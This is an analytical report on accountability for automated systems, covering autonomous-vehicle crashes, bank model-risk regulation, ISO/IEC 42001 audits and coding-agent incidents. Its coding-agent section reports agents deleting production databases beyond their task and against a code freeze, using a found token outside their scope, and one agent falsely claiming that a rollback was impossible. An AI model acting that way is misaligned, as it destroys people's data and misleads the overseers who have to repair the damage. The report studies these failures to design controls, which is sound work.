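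The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permit did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never resumed. The failure to disclose was only one reason for that decision; others included the high cost of running the business and growing competition.

### Reading a record and passing it on

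Uber and Cruise needed different fixes. Uber needed someone to watch a small sample of recordings every week and act on what they found. Cruise's staff did read the record, and an engineer had worked out what had happened within about six hours, so having more engineers study the data would not have helped. Cruise needed a person with the authority to gather those findings, check every statement to regulators against them and correct any that were wrong.

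Taking the operator out of the car also changes who can be blamed for a crash. After the Tempe crash, the courts punished an individual and not the company. The San Francisco car had no operator to prosecute, and the authorities penalised the company. But removing the operator also removed the only person who could have stopped the car in time. A driver or passenger who heard a woman under the car might have braked, but the remote staff could not act before the car had finished moving.

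### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would find

Cruise had both software and organisational failures. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) examined how these failures would appear in an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. They broke the standard into 159 questions and tried to answer them from public documents about the crash. They could answer only 51, and found a nonconformity (an unmet requirement) in 50 of those 51.

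Cruise would not necessarily have failed almost every part of a real audit, because crash investigations document what went wrong and seldom describe routines that worked. The other 108 questions had no answer in the public record. The standard also came out after the crash, in December 2023.

The exercise is more useful for showing that the verdicts do not identify what needs to change. Cruise's poor communication with regulators and its software's decision to pull over both count as major nonconformities, although the first requires new disclosure rules and the second requires new driving software. Surve and colleagues therefore add to each verdict the part of the system at fault, a score for how well the organisation carries out the practice, and a recommended action.

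The researchers also tested the method on an invented robot company. The company met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90%, but only 49 of those had strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under other scoring rules, the share with strong evidence ranged from 22% to 46%. The researchers wrote both the company's documents and the scoring rules, so these figures don't measure how common the gap is in real firms.

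Cruise had a written playbook for serious incidents, which an auditor could have read and approved. But at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it took too much manual work. An auditor would have needed to see a drill or the records of an earlier incident to discover this problem. Even then, the audit would not have tested whether the car could detect a person underneath it.

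### Crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles

When the NTSB published its Tempe report in 2019, companies testing automated vehicles could choose whether to send the federal vehicle-safety regulator an assessment of their own safety. Only 16 had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory and having the regulator evaluate them.

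The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began requiring crash reports in 2021. Its order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2023 Cruise had one day to file its first report. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 allows five days for serious crashes, including those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while walking or cycling. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

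A longer deadline gives a company time to check its facts, but it would not have solved Cruise's problem, because the ten-day report was as incomplete as the first. State rules had gaps as well. California's DMV had a form that asked for a description of the crash, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars on a testing permit. The car in San Francisco had a permit for commercial service, so Cruise did not file the form.

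Crash reports also arrive too late to prevent the first serious accident. The warning signs at Uber were in recordings of ordinary trips on which nobody was hurt, and the federal order does not require a company to review or report those recordings.

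## Banks: model registers, counted overrides and named senior managers

Uber's self-driving division had nobody whose main job was safety, and at Cruise nobody took charge of telling regulators what had happened. Regulators expect large banks to assign such responsibilities in advance. A bank should have an owner for every model that approves loans, sets prices or estimates losses, and people who did not build the model should check whether it works. In Britain, regulators can also fine or ban a senior manager for a failure in their area.

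Banks use the term "model risk management" for the work of checking and controlling models. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Much of banks' model risk management followed that guidance until the two agencies replaced it in April 2026.

### How a bank controls a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring method qualifies whether it is a short formula or a trained AI system. The guidance covered both models that give wrong answers and sound models that people use for the wrong purpose.

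Banks start with a register of their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the 2011 text in 2017. Under its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the register should describe each model's purpose, inputs and permitted uses, when it was last updated, and who is responsible for developing and validating it. Internal auditors check that the list is complete, since organizations can overlook systems, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms.

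The owner usually belongs to the business unit that uses the model and has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". The owner must make sure the model passes validation before use and must report any changes to it.

Validators examine the design, test the model on unusual inputs and compare its predictions with what happened. They should have no stake in the result. The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues require of a human overseer. It also suggested that a record of models the bank changed because of validation would be a sign of influence. An auditor can count those changes, but a validation report alone doesn't show that the bank acted on it.

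Checks continue once the model is in use. Under the 2011 text, only approved people could alter the code, the bank had to log every change, and a material change needed a new validation. When its engineer changed the income figure, the invented lender in the opening example logged the change but broke the other two rules. A validator who ran last year's applications through both versions of the model could have seen rejections jump among parents on leave.

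Banks need validators partly because, as the FDIC text warns, a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A sales team whose bonuses depend on loan volume will object to a model that rejects too many applicants, but it may say nothing about one that accepts too many.

### What changed in April 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance and an older text on credit scoring. The replacement, known as SR 26-2, keeps the register, validation and effective challenge, but in looser terms.

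| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method based on theory | Complex methods only; no simple arithmetic or purely rule-based software |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's importance and other factors warrant |
| People | An owner with ultimate accountability | Individuals responsible for key activities |
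| Overrides | Banks should analyse reasons and results | No mention |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Out of scope |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a trained model that only scores applicants. If a bank uses a language model to summarise an applicant's payslips and passes the summary to a scoring model, the guidance applies only to the scoring model, even though a mistake in the summary can cause a wrong rejection.

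There is a case for treating the two differently, because a bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but a paragraph of advice has no single outcome to compare it with. Banks must still control the excluded systems, which remain subject to the general expectations for risk management, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must sort out the details themselves, especially for AI agents. The agencies promised to ask for public comments on the subject "in the near future", but that request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

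### Turning overrides into data

The 2011 guidance treated an override as evidence about the model. If experts often reverse a model's output, or if doing so consistently improves the results, the model probably needs revision. The guidance therefore called for banks to record why people overrode a model and to track the results. A bank can keep doing this even though the 2026 text does not mention it.

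Suppose a credit model processes 10,000 applications in a year. It recommends approving 8,000 and rejecting 2,000. Loan officers approve 200 of the applicants it would reject and turn down 160 of those it would approve. The override rate is 360 in 10,000, or 3.6%.

The results of the 200 extra loans are more informative than that rate. The model gave these borrowers an average default risk of 8%, so it predicted 16 defaults. A year later, only six had defaulted. If the model's estimates had been right and the defaults were independent, the chance of six or fewer would have been below 1%. The officers had to choose a reason for each override, so the bank can compare predicted and actual defaults for each reason.

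| Officer's reason | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant on parental leave, returning to full salary | 90 | 7 | 1 |
| Signed contract for a better-paid job | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Long-standing customer | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 16 | 6 |

In the parental-leave cases, the model treats a temporary drop in income as permanent. The model's owner could fix this by adding the expected salary as an input and asking the validators to test the new version. The bank could do the same with signed job contracts, though 60 loans is a small sample. Knowing a long-standing customer seems to have helped little, but three defaults instead of four could easily be chance.

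The officers chose applicants about whom they knew something reassuring, so the other 1,800 rejected applicants may well default as often as the model predicts. The bank should therefore not conclude that those rejections were wrong. If the officers' loans had produced 25 defaults instead of six, the bank would have had reason to retrain the officers or restrict their discretion, because overrides help only when people reverse more wrong outputs than right ones.

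The 160 applicants whom officers turned down are harder to assess because the bank never lent to them. The bank could ask a credit bureau whether those who borrowed elsewhere repaid their loans. It could also approve a small random share of such cases and accept the possible losses.

Loans also take time to go bad. For models with long forecasts, the FDIC text recommends early-warning measures alongside the full comparison. For instance, a lender could count missed payments in the first three months and notice the parental-leave problem well before the year is over.

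### Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

A model owner answers to their employer, but in Britain outside regulators can also punish individual managers. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

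Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities describing what that person is in charge of. Banks must also draw up a map showing how the responsibilities fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are easier to see. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. This group includes people who approve trading algorithms.

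To punish a senior manager for a failure in their area, the regulator has to show that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity concerned;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The burden of proof lies with the regulator. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably. The regulator can publicly reprimand a manager, fine them without limit, restrict what they do or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail also commits a separate crime, which has a maximum sentence of seven years.

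At the invented lender, the head of consumer lending did not know that the income figure had changed. Under the British rules, her ignorance would not automatically excuse her. A regulator would ask whether she had set up a process for approving changes and checked that staff followed it, and what she did once complaints arrived. If the process was well run and an engineer had hidden the change, she would have a good defence.

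The regime has no separate role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations function, which is responsible for a bank's internal operations and technology. If a lending model harms customers, the head of lending may also have to answer for it. A good statement of responsibilities should settle beforehand which of the two managers decides whether to switch the model off.

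### A senior manager for model risk

*SS1/23* (2023), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out five principles for model risk management. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model goes further than the US guidance by including methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model whose text would not count as an estimate under that guidance.

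In *PS6/23*, the PRA expects each of these firms to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole system of model controls. Firms may share the role between several people, according to Deloitte's *From principle to practice model risk management takes effect*. The holder can delegate tasks but remains accountable, and must attest every year that the firm complies with the principles. Firms also update a self-assessment at least once a year, and the senior manager is responsible for carrying out the resulting repair plans, according to an article on JD Supra.

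The owner of a mortgage model is accountable for its approvals and rejections, while the senior manager is accountable for whether the bank has a complete register, enough independent validators and a way to make owners fix the problems validators find.

### Does naming people change what they do?

The regulators' own evidence is favourable but weak. In an evaluation the PRA published in December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were assessing themselves in a survey by their own regulator. Every bank also joined the regime on the same day, while the industry was tightening its controls for other reasons, so there was no comparison group to isolate the regime's effect.

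Regulators have rarely fined senior managers. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A later case, closer to the problem of AI systems, began in April 2018, when the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which failed. The failure affected all its branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

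The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A sister company of TSB had built the platform and relied on many suppliers of its own. The sister company had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of that confirmation described what suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB got sufficient assurance.

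There may be few cases because managers behave better for fear of a penalty, or because regulators find it too hard to prove what was reasonable. It is impossible to tell which from the number of fines. A regulator could learn more by examining a random sample of firms for the same fault, such as using unvalidated models, and checking whether it is less common where the responsible manager's duties are specific.

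In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied banks in nineteenth-century New England, where managers could lose household property if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Banks whose managers married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, took on more debt relative to their capital and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that personal financial exposure can affect risk-taking. It is weaker evidence about a regime in which a manager faces a fine only if a regulator can prove that they acted unreasonably, and many years may pass without a case.

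### The paperwork objection

A manager who fears a personal penalty has an incentive to collect evidence of diligence, whether or not it reflects real diligence. They can ask lawyers to narrow their statement of responsibilities, have every meeting minuted and demand a signed assurance from each subordinate. This takes time that staff could spend testing the model. A cautious manager may also refuse to approve an AI system that would make fewer mistakes than the current process, because nobody will investigate them for leaving things as they are.

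The government accepts part of this criticism and said in 2025 that it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from legislation was before the House of Lords in July 2026.

Defenders of the regime can reply that some of this paperwork is useful. A dated note of who approved a model, what they knew and what worried them is the kind of record Cruise's investigators lacked when they tried to establish what staff had shown regulators. A document also does not protect a manager who should have questioned it. Abarca's bank had written confirmation from its supplier, but the PRA fined him partly because that confirmation was inadequate.

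The reply works for records that help someone make a decision, but it does not justify a certificate that a subordinate signs every quarter without checking anything. A bank could tell the two apart by looking for assurances that reported a problem. If 400 quarterly certificates have led to no delay, repair or further question, the bank should either test a sample of them or stop asking for them.

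Naming a senior manager also makes it harder to put all the blame on a loan officer who followed a faulty model, because the regulator will ask who allowed the model to run.

### Who answers when AI harms a customer?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee spent much of 2025 examining AI in finance, and that October it questioned officials from the FCA and the Bank of England (evidence to the Treasury Committee, 2025). The FCA's position was that individuals within firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers.

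In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities for AI.

Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the regulators agreed to act and that the committee published their responses on 16 April. The regulators did not create a new set of rules for AI. The FCA's Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance, also left the senior managers' regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicted that the FCA would clarify how the regime applies to autonomous systems.

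The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, covering the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to prepare for closer supervision by comparing each use of AI with the examples and having evidence ready to show.

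In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. A week later, the FCA set out its approach to AI agents. It reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when an agent does the work, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

A manager who must answer to the regulator also needs to know how much checking is enough. Suppose a bank's agent moves a customer's savings into an account with a long notice period, and the customer then cannot pay a bill. The bank may have to compensate the customer even if no manager was at fault. Whether the manager faces a penalty depends on what they did beforehand. They would be in a stronger position if they had capped the amount an agent could move, required the customer's confirmation for accounts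 that lock money away, and had staff test how the agent handles ambiguous instructions. A supplier's assurance that the agent had been "thoroughly tested" would be little better than the one TSB received.

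## Coding agents that damaged live systems

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software for an engineer. Some can also access the production system, the servers and databases that customers are using. A bank can spend weeks validating a credit model before it affects anyone, but a coding agent with production access can delete a database in seconds. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building and publishing apps, deleted a customer's database. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down after engineers let its own agent, Kiro, make changes.

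### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could reach this data because Replit apps then shared one database between development and live use. Lemkin had assumed there were two. He had also ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because it existed only as text in the conversation and Replit's platform could not enforce it. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty.

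SaaStr does not give the time between the deletion and its discovery. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, Fortune (2025) reports. It also told him, incorrectly, that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack found the feature described in Replit's quick-start documentation, and Lemkin had the database back the next day, according to 80 Level.

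Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the production database and lets it read only a copy. The agent can still delete a table in the development database, and publishing the app also deletes it from the production database. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval before applying it, but a user who approves without reading the warning could still lose data.

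### Amazon and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) allowed its coding agent Kiro to make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it.

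Amazon describes the outage as extremely limited. It affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

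The broad role allowed the deletion to succeed. Nobody stopped it, so the engineer must either have approved it or have let Kiro act without asking. Amazon's statement does not make clear which. It also omits when staff noticed the problem and how they restored the service, though the company's internal review may include these details.

Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access afterwards. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

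### The dispute over who was at fault

Amazon argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with the same role. This is sound as advice on prevention, because a role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro from deleting it, whatever plan the model produced.

"User error" is less convincing as an explanation of the outage. An engineer with the same role might never have considered deleting a live service to fix a fault. Permissions that are tolerable for someone who knows what customers depend on can be too broad for an agent that doesn't. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, the more serious mistake was giving agents their operators' permissions, and whoever set that policy should answer for it. Calling the outage "user error" instead directs attention to the engineer,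 who could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

The Financial Times reports that Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The target is a further reason to examine management's part in the failure, though it does not show why this engineer used Kiro.

Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing failure rates for changes of similar difficulty made with and without agents. A company can't easily tell these changes apart if its agents work under engineers' accounts.

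The argument resumed in March 2026, when four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. An Ars Technica article from 2026, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off…*, describes a briefing note for a meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The removal does not show whether the reference was accurate, since it may have been deleted to correct a mistake or to hide an embarrassing cause.

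Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers can hold a company responsible without settling whether the software or an employee was at fault. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims for completed travel, and the airline refused the refund.

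Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts.

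Amazon's position differs from Air Canada's because Amazon accepts that its own staff caused the outage and denies only that AI did. *Moffatt* therefore helps a customer who wants compensation, but it does not determine whether the engineer, the team that configured the role or the manager who approved Kiro's use must prevent a repeat.

### PocketOS and other cases from 2026

The best-documented deletion of 2026 involved PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April, PocketOS was using an agent made by Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

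The agent encountered a mismatch in login details. It searched for a token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume containing the production database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command.

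The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the data was eventually recovered and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such a deletion.

Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and the AI industry's marketing. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish integrators, who build tools on a provider's model, from providers, deployers and overseers. Here Anthropic was the provider, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the deployer. Railway does not clearly belong to any of these groups, yet it could have prevented the loss by asking for confirmation or keeping the backups elsewhere. PocketOS could have prevented it by keeping the token where the agent could not access it.

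*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count alone cannot show how often agents fail, because that also depends on how many tasks they completed.

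The much larger outages of November 2026, which affected US banks and the National Security Agency, had a different cause. AI had found many security flaws, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank and agency sources told Congress these updates had triggered the failures. The outages are evidence about hurried changes to old computer systems, not about agents deleting things on their own.

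### Why agents strain the three controls

A person can override an agent only if they notice its mistake before it is complete. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. At that rate, a person who took five seconds to understand what was happening and press stop would have lost more than 2,300 files. At PocketOS, the agent sent only one command, so stopping it afterwards would probably have made no difference.

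An agent's explanation of its own actions is also unreliable as a record. Lemkin could have lost his data permanently by believing the agent's claim that rollback was impossible, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. At PocketOS the agent produced a written "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken, but The Verge advises caution because the chatbot supplied some of the details. As with Anthropic's test transcripts, investigators have to compare the explanation with records of what the software did.

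Those records may not identify the agent. Suppose an engineer called Maria Silva asks an agent to repair a report, and the agent deletes the system behind it. The table compares the log entries when the agent uses her account and when it has its own identity.

| | Agent uses Silva's account | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | M. Silva | Repair agent 12 |
| On whose behalf | Not recorded | M. Silva |
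| Task | Not recorded | Restore missing cost figures |
| Action | Delete environment | Delete environment |
| Approved by | Not recorded | Nobody |

Silva's manager would conclude from the first log that she had deleted the system. The second log also shows that the deletion went far beyond the task and that nobody approved it.

### Separate identities and narrower permissions

A separate identity lets a company give the agent fewer permissions than its operator has and revoke them without locking the operator out. Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task requires. Replit applied this principle when it removed the agent's ability to write to production databases.

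The agent at PocketOS used a token that belonged to neither its task nor its own account, so giving the agent an identity would not have been enough to protect the company. PocketOS also needed to restrict what the token could do and store it where the agent could not read it.

Permissions can be too coarse even when the agent uses the right account. An agent that corrects customer records needs write access to the database, which may also let it erase every record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore distinguishes access control, which covers the data an agent can reach, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts. For example, a database could let an agent correct 20 records but block an attempt to delete 10,000 and alert a person.

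### Approval before irreversible steps

The database or hosting service should enforce such a stop, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first, just as one ignored Lemkin's freeze. The person who receives the request must also read it.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Like an override rate, this figure does not measure how carefully people examined the requests. People often cite it as evidence of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining them, but most of the requests may have been harmless and rightly approved. A company could measure scrutiny by timing approvals or planting test requests.

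Data that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests that people supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work when an agent is slowly heading towards a bad design, but it gives little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

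A company can require approval only for steps it cannot undo. Suppose an agent makes 150 approval requests a day and an engineer spends 20 seconds on each, for a total of 50 minutes. If only three are for irreversible steps, the engineer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 15. The other 147 steps could proceed without approval if the agent's permissions are narrow and its changes are easy to reverse.

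For the most damaging steps, a second engineer can also approve the request. AWS normally had this check, and it would have given someone not working with Kiro a chance to ask why the agent was about to delete a live environment.

### Rollback as a form of override

When an agent acts too quickly for anyone to stop it, people can still override it afterwards by restoring the earlier state. Replit saves checkpoints that include an app's files, settings and database contents. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can also restore a production database to a chosen moment, going back up to seven days on the Core plan.

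Restoring saved copies works only if the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the volume that the agent erased. A company can keep copies under a different account where the agent has no permissions, and practise restoring them. The practice also teaches staff which recovery options exist, so they do not have to ask the agent.

Someone must also discover the damage in time. Let *D* be the delay before discovery and *H* the length of the saved history. A restore to the moment before the damage is possible only if:

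*D* < *H*

People usually notice a deleted database within hours. But if an agent changes some prices on a Monday without anyone noticing, and a customer complains on the Wednesday of the following week, *D* is nine days and a seven-day history no longer contains the correct prices. Reviewing the log every few days would protect against this better than a faster restore.

Restoring a backup can erase good data. If a company makes one backup a day and the damage occurs at a random time, it loses an average of 12 hours of records made before the damage. It must also re-enter whatever customers did between the damage and the repair. Restoring a backup can't recall an email, reverse a payment to a stranger or make a published password secret again, so an agent needs approval before taking these actions.

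### Logs that the agent cannot edit

An agent with administrator rights on a server can delete the log stored there, deliberately or while clearing disk space. The hash chain described earlier would expose an altered entry but could not bring back a missing file. A company can instead send each entry to a separate system where the agent has no permission to change or delete it.

The database or hosting service should write the log entry, since it records the command it received and the result. The agent's description of its plan can go alongside, marked as the agent's output. With such a record, Lemkin could have checked what the agent had deleted and when. SaaStr has since recommended logging every action an agent takes and requiring explicit human authorisation for any access to production.

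### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents in February 2026. The institute invited comments on how organisations should identify an agent, limit its authority, and log its actions so that they can trace each one to the person who authorised it. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate such methods using existing identity standards, but imposed no requirements.

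Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, give the agent an identity that can be traced to an accountable person or department, and require human approval at defined points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to check regularly that this human oversight works, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

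The framework holds people and organisations accountable for what their agents do, and it recommends dividing duties among developers, deployers and users in advance. A company in PocketOS's position would agree with its hosting company on who must confirm a deletion and where backups are kept. A small customer may have little power to negotiate such terms and may need to choose a different supplier.

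## ISO/IEC 42001: what the standard asks for and what an auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023, and the European standards body CEN adopted the text of ISO/IEC (2023) unchanged in March 2026. The standard is voluntary, as is Singapore's framework for AI agents, which an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. But an organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must satisfy an outside auditor.

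ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for recording events but does not explicitly require anyone to read the records. It has no separate control for human oversight. It requires organisations to assign roles, but not to name an owner for each AI system. An organisation can add these requirements itself, and an auditor can then hold it to them.

### Requirements, controls and guidance

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's situation and the scope of its management system (4), leadership (5), planning and risk (6), resources and documents (7), operation (8), evaluation (9) and improvement (10). In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. To conform, an organisation must meet every requirement in these clauses.

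Annex A lists 38 reference controls under nine headings, such as the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers and customers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) gives the same count, but other summaries differ. The compliance-software company Hicomply (2025) lists 11 categories, including "accountability and human oversight", which is not a heading in the standard.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A, even though the controls use the word "shall". It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A to see whether it has missed any, and adds its own where those in the annex aren't enough. It then lists the controls in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each one. It can exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it. It can also exclude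 a control for one AI system and keep it for another.

Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control. ISO labels this annex "normative", a term it usually uses for binding text, but almost all of the guidance is worded with "should" or "can". An organisation must consider the guidance but need not justify departing from it. An auditor can therefore ask how the organisation chose its method, but can't fail it merely for choosing a different method from the one in Annex B.

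### One risk from assessment to correction

Suppose the invented lender had adopted the standard before its engineer changed the income figure, and had identified a risk that its credit model would reject people whose income had fallen only temporarily. The table shows how the clauses apply to that risk.

| Clause | What the lender does | What an auditor can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 and 6.1.4: assess | Estimates how often this could happen and what it would cost applicants | Risk and impact assessments |
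| 6.1.3: choose controls | Requires the model's owner to approve every change to an input | Statement of applicability, treatment plan, managers' approval |
| 8.1: operate | Tests and approves changes before they go live | Test results and approvals |
| 9.1: measure | Compares rejection rates for applicants on leave each month | Monthly figures |
| 9.2: internal audit | Has someone from another department check the approvals | Audit report |
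| 9.3: management review | Has top management discuss the audit and the monthly trend | Minutes with decisions |
| 10.2: correct | Finds the cause of any failure and repairs it | Record of the cause, the action and its result |

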